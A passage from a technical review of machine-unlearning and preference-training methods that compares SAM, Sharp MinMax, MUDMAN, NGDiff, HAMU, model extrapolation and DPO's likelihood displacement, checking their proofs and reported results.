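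The proof requires the noise to have enough dimensions that different images' noise vectors are nearly at right angles. It also treats the retain and forget gradients as equally large, which may be reasonable at the start, but ascent makes the gradients of forgotten examples grow.

In a second lemma, Tang and Khanna argue that SAM learns the retained signal faster than SGD, by a factor that grows with the squared length of the signal vector, and that SGD's weight on the retain loss must be larger by the same factor. The claim about the weights cannot hold literally, because their theory restricts the weight to values between 0.5 and 1, so one weight can never be twice the other. The derivation compares the weakest signals from which the two optimizers can learn, then treats the ratio of those signals as a difference in speed.

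The formula for the minimum retain weight is also doubtful. It sets the weight to the retained share of the data, which is 0.94 when a model must forget 3,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. But each batch contains equal numbers of retained and forgotten images, so gradients of equal size would cancel at a weight of 0.5. In the experiments, runs started to fail at weights still above the predicted minimum.

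The experiments support the qualitative claim that SAM tolerates a smaller retain weight. As Tang and Khanna lowered the retain weight, models that used SGD for both training and unlearning deteriorated first. Models that used adaptive SAM, which scales the inner step to the size of each parameter, kept their performance longest.

### An average gain that hides a loss

The main experiments used ResNet-50 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Tang and Khanna chose forget sets by memorization score, which is the chance that a model classifies an image correctly after training on it, minus the chance without it. They tested sets with high, middle and low scores, each about 5% of the data. The trade-off score compares an unlearned model's accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, $A_r$, $A_f$ and $A_t$, with those of a retrained model, marked with stars:

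$$\left[1-(A_r^*-A_r)\right]\left[1-(A_f-A_f^*)\right]\left[1-(A_t^*-A_t)\right].$$

The score uses signed differences, so forgetting more than the retrained model does raises it.

On CIFAR-100, gradient difference with SGD scored 78.3, 83.3 and 83.7 on the high, middle and low sets, starting from a model that SGD had trained. SAM with a radius of 0.1 scored 81.3, 75.1 and 94.2. The average rose from 81.8 to 83.5, but the middle set lost eight points. The accuracies explain why:

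| Forget set | Optimizer | Retained images | Forgotten images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SGD | 92.9% | 12.9% | 68.2% |
| High | SAM | 98.6% | 19.0% | 72.8% |
| Middle | SGD | 93.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Middle | SAM | 98.9% | 80.1% | 72.2% |

The trade-off scores imply that the retrained models classified about 3% of the high set and 57% of the middle set correctly. SGD came closer to both figures. SAM did less damage but also forgot less, especially on the middle set. The low set contains almost nothing to forget, because a model that never saw those images still classifies them correctly, so SAM's ten-point gain there mostly reflects better retained and test accuracy.

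ImageNet shows the same pattern. SAM lowered the score by about one point on the high and middle sets and raised it by four on the low set, so the whole average gain comes from the low set. Across three random seeds, adaptive SAM improved the ImageNet average from 83.5 to 84.8, much more than the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, the improvement from 82.8 to 84.0 was about one standard deviation. Comparing SGD and SAM at equal forgetting would show more clearly whether SAM offers a better trade-off or just unlearns less aggressively.

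Tang and Khanna also conclude that SAM improves privacy, but their figures probably show the opposite. They trained an attack to tell training images from unseen ones and treated a lower score on the forget set as better. Adaptive SAM lowered the average score for gradient difference from 42.1 to 38.4. But in nearly every run, the attack score is close to 100 minus the accuracy on forgotten images. This would make sense if the score were the percentage of forget-set images that the attack classifies as unseen, and a lower score would then mean less forgetting.

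### Sharp MinMax

Since SGD often forgot more than SAM, Tang and Khanna tried to combine SAM's protection of retained data with even sharper forgetting. Their method, Sharp MinMax, divides the weights into two groups. SAM trains one group on the retain set, and sharpness maximization trains the other on the forget set. If $F = -L$ is the negated forget loss, the second group minimizes

$$F(\theta) - \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}F(\theta+\delta)-F(\theta)\right] \approx -L(\theta)-\rho\lVert g\rVert.$$

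This rewards large gradients, as the reversed version of SAM does. The aim is to overfit the forgotten images so that the model unlearns them without affecting similar ones. The forget group contained 30% of the weights on CIFAR-100 and 5% on ImageNet.

The table gives trade-off scores for models that SGD had trained. In the "split weights" rows, SGD trains both groups.

| Data and method | High | Middle | Low |
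|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, gradient difference with SGD | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient difference with SAM | 81.3 | 75.1 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100, split weights with SGD | 70.8 | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Sharp MinMax | 90.6 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet, gradient difference with SGD | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet, gradient difference with SAM | 77.9 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet, split weights with SGD | 73.4 | 80.9 | 86.3 |
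| ImageNet, Sharp MinMax | 86.5 | 86.8 | 90.0 |

On CIFAR-100's middle set, Sharp MinMax reduced accuracy on forgotten images to 60.9%, almost the same as with SGD, while keeping accuracy on retained images at 97.4%. Splitting the weights and training both groups with SGD did worse than ordinary gradient difference, so the split alone was not enough. But Sharp MinMax changes how both groups are trained, so these results don't show whether making the forget group sharp helps. Training the retain group with SAM and the forget group with SGD would test that.

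The published algorithm raises more doubts. The text assigns the weights most important to the forget set to the forget group, but the pseudocode selects those with the smallest gradients. The pseudocode also negates the forget loss and then applies an ordinary SAM step. Unless the forget optimizer reverses its inner step, this seeks flat forgetting, not sharp forgetting. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check both points in the code first. (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, use the curvature of the training loss to decide which weights to update, which is another way to make such a split.)

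The advantage also varied between settings. Sharp MinMax was not the best method on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen forget images. In a small vision transformer trained with AdamW, Sharp MinMax with adaptive SAM scored 76.3 on CIFAR-100's high set, while gradient difference with adaptive SAM scored 82.9.

### Flat forgetting against relearning

Fan and colleagues used SAM for a different purpose, to make forgetting withstand relearning. They treat relearning as a contest in which the attacker may move the weights by at most $\rho$:

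$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}F(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)\right].$$

Here $F$ is any forget loss that training minimizes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss $L_r$. Solving the inner problem to first order gives SAM's inner step.

They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using the biology questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Lower accuracy is better in every column.

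| Method | Before the attack | 20 texts, one epoch | 20 texts, three epochs | 60 texts, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM helped a lot against the weaker attacks, and general-knowledge scores changed by at most three points. But when the attack used 60 texts, most of the forgotten knowledge returned even with SAM. RMU benefited least; it changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Extending SAM's inner step to earlier layers made RMU somewhat more resistant.

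On the MUSE benchmark the gains were smaller. With SAM, recitation after relearning was 58.4 instead of 67.5 for the Harry Potter books and 51.5 instead of 56.6 for BBC news articles. The original model scored 58.3 on the news articles, so relearning restored most of its ability to recite them with or without SAM. Lang and colleagues' later hybrid optimizer held up better than SAM on the same benchmark.

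The radius needs tuning. In the tests on the books, a radius of 0.001 did not reduce recitation after relearning. A radius of 0.1 reduced it to 53.0, but knowledge of retained facts fell from 34.7 without SAM to 23.9. Scores on forgotten material were still zero before the attack, so the harm was to retained knowledge, although Fan and colleagues write that a large radius prevents the model from forgetting. They used 0.01 in the main tests.

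### Does flatness explain the resistance?

The formula covers only attacks that move the weights a tiny distance. A single Adam step that moves each of seven billion weights by $10^{-5}$ covers a distance of about 0.84, more than 80 times SAM's radius of 0.01. An Adam step is less precisely aimed than SAM's inner step, so distance alone doesn't determine how much damage it does. Still, the resistance Fan and colleagues measured must extend well beyond the region SAM checks, and the formula doesn't guarantee this.

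They also tried other ways of smoothing the forget loss. After three epochs of relearning on 20 texts, accuracy was 41% with SAM, 48% with a penalty on curvature and 57% with a direct penalty on gradient size. SAM and the gradient penalty are equivalent to first order, so either higher-order effects matter or the two needed different tuning. Averaging the weights from late in the run needs no extra gradients and worked almost as well as SAM after one epoch of relearning (31% against 30%), but accuracy rose to 57% after three epochs.

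Plots of the loss around the unlearned models look much smoother with SAM, but they show only random directions, while relearning follows a direction that lowers the forget loss.

NPO with SAM may also resist relearning because it forgets more deeply, since SAM can keep NPO's gradient larger for longer. WMDP accuracy before an attack can't be used to check this, because plain NPO already reduces it to chance. The missing control is a longer run of plain NPO that reaches the same forget loss as NPO with SAM. If that model resisted relearning equally well, flatness would not be the main cause.

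### Flat or sharp?

Tang and Khanna favour a flat loss on retained data, while Fan and colleagues apply SAM only to the forget loss. For forgotten data, whether a flat or sharp loss is better depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If others can fine-tune the model, a high, flat forget loss is better, because a sharp one has a large gradient and a short step in the right direction could restore the forgotten material.

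Tang and Khanna recommend sharpness for removing specific examples, as a privacy request might require, and flatness for removing a general concept. This advice makes sense when users can only query the model, but following it is riskier when they can download the weights, because the person who made the request would presumably want the forgetting to survive fine-tuning too.

Tang and Khanna report that Sharp MinMax withstands relearning, and they attribute this to the attack mainly affecting the sharp part of the model. That explanation is surprising, because what the model forgot should be easiest to recover from that part. If their code follows the published pseudocode, the forget group may be flat, which would fit the result better.

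Flatness does not help if the model has forgotten too much. A model retrained without the forget data often still gives the forgotten answers a moderate probability. If unlearning has pushed that probability much lower, SAM only makes the overshoot harder to undo. It therefore makes sense to choose a bounded forget loss and a stopping point first, and to add SAM with a separate inner step only if the forgetting has to survive fine-tuning.

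## Combining forget and retain gradients, or avoiding ascent

Most unlearning runs compute one gradient on the forget set and one on the retain set, then add them before the optimizer takes a step. If the forget gradient is ten times as large as the retain gradient, it largely determines how the weights change. An unlearning method can instead compare the sizes and signs of the two gradients before combining them, or avoid ascent altogether.

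### A four-weight example

Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the retain loss, $g_f$ the gradient of the forget loss, and $u = -g_f$, so that training subtracts both $g_r$ and $u$. For a model with four weights, suppose

$$g_r = (0.7,\ 0.1,\ -0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad u = (-4,\ 2,\ -4,\ -8).$$

These have lengths 1 and 10. Their signs agree on the second and third weights, where the forget update also helps retained data, but it harms that data on the first and fourth.

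The table shows what each rule subtracts from the weights and how much each loss then changes. All changes are first-order estimates, in units of the learning rate.

| Rule | Subtracted from the weights | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (−3.3, 2.1, −4.5, −7.5) | +3.6 | +95.4 |
| Normalize each gradient to length 1, then add | (0.3, 0.3, −0.9, −0.3) | −0.54 | +5.4 |
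| Normalize, mask the forget part, then add | (0.7, 0.3, −0.9, 0.5) | −1.22 | −2.6 |
| The same, with the forget part five times as long | (0.7, 1.1, −2.5, 0.5) | −2.1 | +5.4 |

Simply adding the forget and retain gradients hurts performance on the retained data. Normalization improves both losses, but the forget update still moves the first and fourth weights in the wrong direction for the retained data.

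Masking sets the forget part to zero on those two weights. The retain loss falls further, but the forget loss falls too, because the retain step lowers it more than the remaining forget part raises it. The masked forget part cannot raise the retain loss to first order, so it can be made longer. Making it five times as long raises the forget loss as much as normalization alone does, and lowers the retain loss almost four times as far. But the whole step is then nearly three times as long, which makes first-order estimates less reliable.

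These figures apply to plain gradient steps. If the masked gradient goes into Adam, the momentum buffer can still move a weight whose current forget gradient is zero.

### Disruption masking in MUDMAN

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* calls this rule disruption masking. Sondej, Yang and colleagues combine it with gradient normalization and meta-learning, which here means rehearsing the attack that the model should withstand. Each round of training has three steps:

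- The main model takes a descent step on retained data, using a running average of retain gradients.
- A copy called the adversary takes a descent step on the forget set. At intervals, the code replaces it with a fresh copy of the main model.
- The code computes the unlearning gradient on the adversary, divides it by its length, masks it using the signs of the retain average, and applies it to the main model.

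Sondej and colleagues suspect that plain ascent often switches off the part of a network that holds some knowledge without erasing the knowledge. Gradients then no longer reach that part, so ascent cannot remove the knowledge. Training the adversary on the forget set would switch that part back on.

They tested models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights, changing only the first layer of each feed-forward block. For each method they ran hundreds of trials with different settings, fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget set again, and measured how high the forget loss remained. They rejected trials in which the retain loss rose by more than about 0.05, to hold the methods to similar limits on damage.

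MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier meta-learning method, which was simplified by leaving out its initial noise step. Most of the gain came from masking. Removing meta-learning or normalization usually hurt performance, but in some setups it made no significant difference. In a test on the smallest model, the forget loss after relearning was 4.80 without normalization and 8.51 with it. Normalizing each weight matrix separately, or normalizing after the mask, gave about 7.6.

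Other variants help explain why masking works. When Sondej and colleagues searched for the share of weights to update, the search settled near 50%, which is about how often the two signs agree. Averaging retain gradients over many batches helped, but averaging forget gradients did not.

The MUDMAN team also tried projection, which removes only the part of the forget update that points against the retain gradient. In the four-weight example, projection keeps 79% of the update's first-order effect on the forget loss, compared with 20% for masking. But projection leaves harmful changes on the first and fourth weights and relies on the change to the third to offset them. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same project, says that projection helped but did not go far enough.

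Masking adds little overhead. MUDMAN stores the model plus three extra copies of the weights it trains, and runs five forward or backward passes per round. Because it trains so few layers, it uses less memory than ordinary full training with SGD.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. After relearning, the original model scored 43.5% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. In a comment on the progress report, a reader said MUDMAN's results on these questions were surprisingly weak and asked whether the relearning had run long enough. The team agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming. They blamed insufficient selectivity and a forget set that overlapped little with the test questions. They promised longer relearning curves in later work.

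### Normalized gradient difference

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, use normalization without a mask. Their method, NGDiff, subtracts

$$d = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

times the learning rate $\eta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, the first-order changes are

$$\Delta L_r = -\eta\lVert g_r\rVert(1-\cos\theta), \qquad \Delta L_f = \eta\lVert g_f\rVert(1-\cos\theta).$$

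The retain loss therefore never rises and the forget loss never falls, if the step is small enough. When the gradients point the same way, $d$ is zero and training stalls.

NGDiff also sets its own learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss a short distance ahead and behind along $d$, fits a parabola, and moves to its lowest point. If the losses behind, at and ahead of the current weights are 0.110, 0.100 and 0.094, the parabola is lowest at twice the test distance, so the learning rate doubles. This adds less than 10% to the computing time. The rule doesn't use the forget loss, which has no best step length because it can rise without limit.

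On the 10% TOFU task, NGDiff usually had the best balance. The table gives the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones, which was about 1 on both sets before unlearning.

| Model | Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Phi-1.5 | NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phi-1.5 | NGDiff | 0.02 | 0.75 |
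| Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | NGDiff | 0.002 | 0.72 |

The comparison with NPO is unfair because NPO had no retain term here, so the comparison with gradient difference is better evidence. With a fixed learning rate, NGDiff still scored 0.61 on Phi-1.5's retain set, so normalization accounts for most of the gain. The automatic learning rate does not help every method, since it lowered gradient difference's score from 0.31 to 0.03.

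NGDiff failed on small models that had to forget BBC news articles. The score on retained facts fell from 0.37 to 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and from 0.39 to 0.03 for Falcon-1B. With gradient difference that put 90% of the weight on retaining, Phi-1.5 scored 0.28 and Falcon-1B scored 0.21. Bu and colleagues' own scores contradict their claim that NGDiff still performs well on these models.

They also prove that NGDiff ends at a point where neither loss can improve without worsening the other. The proof treats any point where the combined gradient is zero as a global minimum of the combined loss, but there is usually no such minimum when the forget loss is unbounded.

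When a bounded forget loss's gradient shrinks, normalization cancels the shrinkage, as Adam does, but without Adam's delay. If NPO's gradient falls to a hundredth of its earlier size, dividing it by its length restores it to full size in the same step.

### HAMU's constrained step

HAMU, by Chen and colleagues, asks for a set amount of forgetting at every step. Among all weight changes $\Delta$ no longer than $R$, it chooses the one that lowers the retain loss most while raising the forget loss by at least $Q$:

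$$\min_\Delta\ g_r\cdot\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta \ge Q,\quad \lVert\Delta\rVert\le R.$$

If ordinary descent on the retain set already raises the forget loss by $Q$, HAMU takes that step. Otherwise it moves just far enough along $g_f$ to gain $Q$, and spends the rest of the allowed length on the part of the retain gradient at right angles to $g_f$:

$$\Delta = \frac{Q}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f - \sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}}\;\frac{g_{r\perp}}{\lVert g_{r\perp}\rVert}.$$

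Chen and colleagues clip both gradients to length 1 and usually set $Q = 0.5\eta$. In the four-weight example, the retain loss then falls by 0.54 and the forget loss rises by 5.0, almost the same as with NGDiff. Unlike NGDiff, HAMU has an adjustable target and a stopping rule. If both clipped gradients have length 1, HAMU stops when they come within 30 degrees of each other, because no small step can then reach $Q$ without raising the retain loss.

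A second version of HAMU swaps the roles of the forget and retain sets, so it guarantees progress on retained data. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues made the forget set gradually more similar to the retain set. When 75% of the forget set was a random mixture, only the two HAMU versions clearly improved one loss without worsening the other. When the forget set was fully random, the first version worsened performance on retained data and the second failed to forget.

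The guarantees hold only for small steps. On Llama-2-7B, the second version slightly worsened the retain loss it was meant to improve until Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate.

### A smaller step for the forget set

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use a much simpler safeguard. They multiply the forget step by a constant $c$ below 1:

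$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g_r + c\,\eta g_f.$$

The full method can also shrink the weights slightly and add random noise at each step. For a strongly convex loss, the paper proves an upper bound on the final retain error. Without noise or shrinking, the part of this bound that remains after long training is proportional to $c + c^2/4$, so cutting $c$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers it about twelvefold.

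Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and a constant cannot offset a growing gradient. In the one-logit model, setting $c = 0.1$ only makes the same collapse take ten times as long.

In a test of unlearning a random 30% of Tiny ImageNet from an image classifier, ascent with the smaller step left an average gap of 2.4 percentage points from a retrained model across four measures, compared with 5.0 points for fine-tuning on retained data alone. Noise and shrinking without ascent also left a gap of 2.4 points, so ascent was not essential.

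If the forget and retain steps use separate Adam optimizers, the forget coefficient $c$ has to multiply the forget optimizer's learning rate, because Adam cancels a constant factor on the loss. If the code adds the two gradients before a shared Adam step, $c$ can multiply the forget loss.

### Do forget gradients shrink or grow?

Sondej and colleagues introduced normalization because gradient norms shrank late in unlearning, but Garg and colleagues saw norms climb to about $10^5$ during gradient difference. Bu and colleagues found that NGDiff scaled the forget gradient down more than the retain gradient, so the forget gradient had the larger norm. Chen and colleagues report that both gradients usually had norms above 1.

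Much of this conflict is only apparent. A forget gradient can shrink and still be larger than the retain gradient, and a norm above 1 doesn't show whether the gradient is growing or shrinking. Only the observations by Sondej and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues clearly disagree about the direction of that change.

The loss explains part of the difference. For some WMDP runs, MUDMAN used a loss that pushes predictions towards equal probability for every token, and its gradient vanishes once the probabilities are equal. But MUDMAN also used plain negated cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the logits does not vanish.

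Which model the gradient is computed on probably matters more. MUDMAN computes it on the adversary, which is learning the forget set by descent, and the adversary's cross-entropy gradient shrinks as it learns an answer better. Garg and colleagues computed the gradient on the model that was doing the forgetting.

Sondej and colleagues trained the layers that can switch neurons off. A neuron that is off passes no gradient to its weights, so the gradient on those weights can vanish while the gradient on the logits is still large.

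The stage of training matters too. MUDMAN's limit on retain loss kept its models close to where they started, whereas the runs by Garg and colleagues continued for 1,000 steps as the weights grew. No experiment has separated these causes, so it is safest to record the forget gradient's norm during a run. Normalization can help in either case because it fixes the size of the forget update, but a run with an unbounded loss still needs a separate stopping rule.

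### Memorize, then step the other way

Model extrapolation avoids ascent during training. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues first train a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better, by ordinary descent. A second loss term keeps its predictions on retained data close to the original ones. They then move from the original weights $\theta_0$ in the direction opposite to the change:

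$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{memorize}} - \theta_0).$$

If memorizing raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and $\alpha = 4$, the weight in the final model is 0.42.

Training is now ordinary descent, so gradients shrink as it proceeds and the usual settings for momentum and Adam work as intended. Instead of choosing when to stop, developers choose $\alpha$, which they can do after training. Computing five models with different values of $\alpha$ took 4.7 seconds for Llama-2-7B, although each model still needs evaluation.

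The method assumes that the model's outputs change almost linearly along this line through weight space, so that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect. This holds exactly in the one-logit model. If memorizing raises an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9%, extrapolation lowers it from 99% to 91% at $\alpha = 1$, 49% at $\alpha = 2$, 1% at $\alpha = 4$ and about one in a million at $\alpha = 8$. A large $\alpha$ can overshoot, just as a long ascent run can.

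In a real network, the line may soon leave the region where this approximation works. The damage to retained predictions also grows along the line. Near the original weights, the divergence that the second loss term penalizes grows with the square of the distance, so $\alpha = 4$ multiplies it by about 16. Huang and colleagues prove that descent trains the memorizing model without collapse, but the proof does not cover the extrapolated model.

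Extrapolation also fails if the model already fits the forget set perfectly, because neither descent nor ascent then has a gradient to follow. If the fit is almost perfect, the weight change from descent may be mostly noise, which $\alpha$ then amplifies.

NegMerge is meant to remove such noise. It fine-tunes several copies of a model on the forget set with different training settings, averages the weight changes whose signs agree across all copies, and subtracts these averages from the original weights. For a single weight, changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 average to 0.02, while changes of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01 count as zero. Unlike disruption masking, NegMerge does not compare signs with the retain gradient, so a consistent change may still harm performance on retained data. Sondej and colleagues tried favouring weights on which several forget gradients agreed and found no benefit, but they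 combined gradients within an ascent run, not the results of complete fine-tuning runs.

### Extrapolation compared with NPO

Huang and colleagues found that NPO and extrapolation move the weights in similar directions, so the main difference may be how well developers can control how far the weights move. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news articles.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
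|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |
| NPO without a retain term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ by default, but values between 0.5 and 2 came closer to the retrained model here. On a privacy test, a value between 4 and 8 came closest, so no single $\alpha$ matched the retrained model on every measure.

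NPO's scores of zero are mostly due to the missing retain term. With a retain term, NPO scored 57 on forgotten facts and 38 on retained facts in tests by Fan and colleagues. Extrapolation still looks much better, although the two groups used different setups.

The TOFU results are less convincing. Extrapolation at $\alpha = 4$ reached a forget quality of 0.06 with a utility of 0.65, compared with 0.007 and 0.63 for NPO. A forget quality of 0.06 barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05. NPO did far better in the tests by Fan and colleagues, which suggests that the NPO baseline here was weak. Plain ascent also kept a utility of 0.63, so these runs did not produce the collapse that extrapolation is meant to avoid.

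Training takes about as much computation per example as NPO. Extrapolation needs three copies of the model instead of two, but the subtraction can run outside GPU memory. Extrapolation is worth trying when ascent is unstable and the model still has some loss on the forget set, starting with a small $\alpha$ and testing retained abilities after each increase.

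## Training on rejected responses

Preference training also pushes the probability of some outputs up and others down, but here both are answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the widely used method DPO. It needs a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$, a rejected answer $y^-$ and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training.

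### One weight for both pushes

Let $d^+$ be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $d^-$ the same for the rejected response. DPO minimizes

$$L = -\log\sigma(b\Delta), \qquad \Delta = d^+ - d^-, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has separated the two answers, and $b$ sets how soon the loss levels off. The gradient is

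$$\nabla L = -b\,\sigma(-b\Delta)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

A descent step therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one with the same weight, which starts at $b/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows. At the usual $b = 0.1$ it shrinks slowly, and is still about 40% of its starting value at a margin of 14.

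The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. If both start at 10%, and the chosen answer drops to 5% while the rejected one drops to 0.1%, the margin is 3.9 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. If the chosen answer instead doubles to 20% and the rejected one is unchanged, the loss falls only to 0.66. The chosen answer's contribution is also limited because its log-probability cannot rise above zero, whereas the rejected answer's can fall indefinitely. A chosen answer that starts at 50% can add at most 0.69 to the margin, so any further growth has to come from making the rejected answer less likely.

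### The squeezing effect

In this example, a softmax assigns four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. An ascent step on option $y$ adds $\eta(p - e_y)$ to the logits, so among the other options, the most likely one's logit rises most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$.

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
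| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than ten. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down A instead raises all the other options.

For a small step, the log-probability of any other option $i$ changes by $\eta$ times

$$p_i - \Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y\Big).$$

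An option gains only if its probability exceeds the part in brackets. When the target is D, that threshold is 0.53, and only A exceeds it. When the target is A, the threshold is negative, so every other option gains. If the distribution is flatter, with the target D at 1% and the other three options at 33% each, the threshold is 0.32, so all three gain. The most likely option other than the target always gains, because the sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability.

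Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the target is already unlikely. Both conditions are common when the answers in a preference dataset come from people or other models, since the model being trained may assign them low probability.

DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which complicates this. If both answers are single tokens, the $p$ terms in the two gradients cancel, and the step only raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected one's. If B were chosen and D rejected, B would rise from 20% to 41%. Longer answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, each token of the rejected response has its own context, where ascent acts alone and can cause squeezing. These changes also affect other contexts through the shared weights.

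Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of chosen responses, rejected responses and a range of similar responses while fine-tuning language models. Every response they tracked lost probability during DPO, whereas chosen responses rarely did during ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The decline was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, which fits the theory if the extra training made the distributions more peaked. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing also explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO, since probability concentrates on the outputs that were already most likely.

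*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small language model, using a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and of rejected responses by 26.4, and raised that of the most likely output by 5.9. A fall of 11.9 divides a response's probability by about 150,000. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, though, it lowers each token's probability by only 11%, so the model may still seem to work normally.

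### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the probability of chosen answers while the preference loss improves. They show that it can happen even with single-token answers, where the simple calculation above predicts a rise. That prediction can fail because a real model computes all its logits from a shared hidden state, so it cannot move each one separately, and words with related meanings respond to that state in related ways.

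A one-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and increasing it by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by 1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" has to increase the number, because that lowers the logit of "Never" more than the logit of "No", but it also raises the logit of "Yes".

| Word | Before | After one unit | After two units |
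|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | 29% | 76% |
| No (chosen) | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 8.5 to about 63, so the preference loss falls throughout, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, they fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

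| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

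The size of the drop in probability is a poor predictor of harm. Llama-3-8B lost almost all its probability on "Yes", but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When the two words in the pair had similar meanings, the probability often moved to the opposite answer.

The same thing happened with full sentences when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge preferred refusals. DPO instead reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

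They also derived a score for finding harmful pairs in advance. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

and it is high when the two answers look alike to the model. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, chosen answers lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

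Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. Refusal rates fell again when the filter kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so it has to be strict. The simplest lesson for dataset builders is to avoid pairs in which both answers do the same thing.

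### Bounding the rejected term

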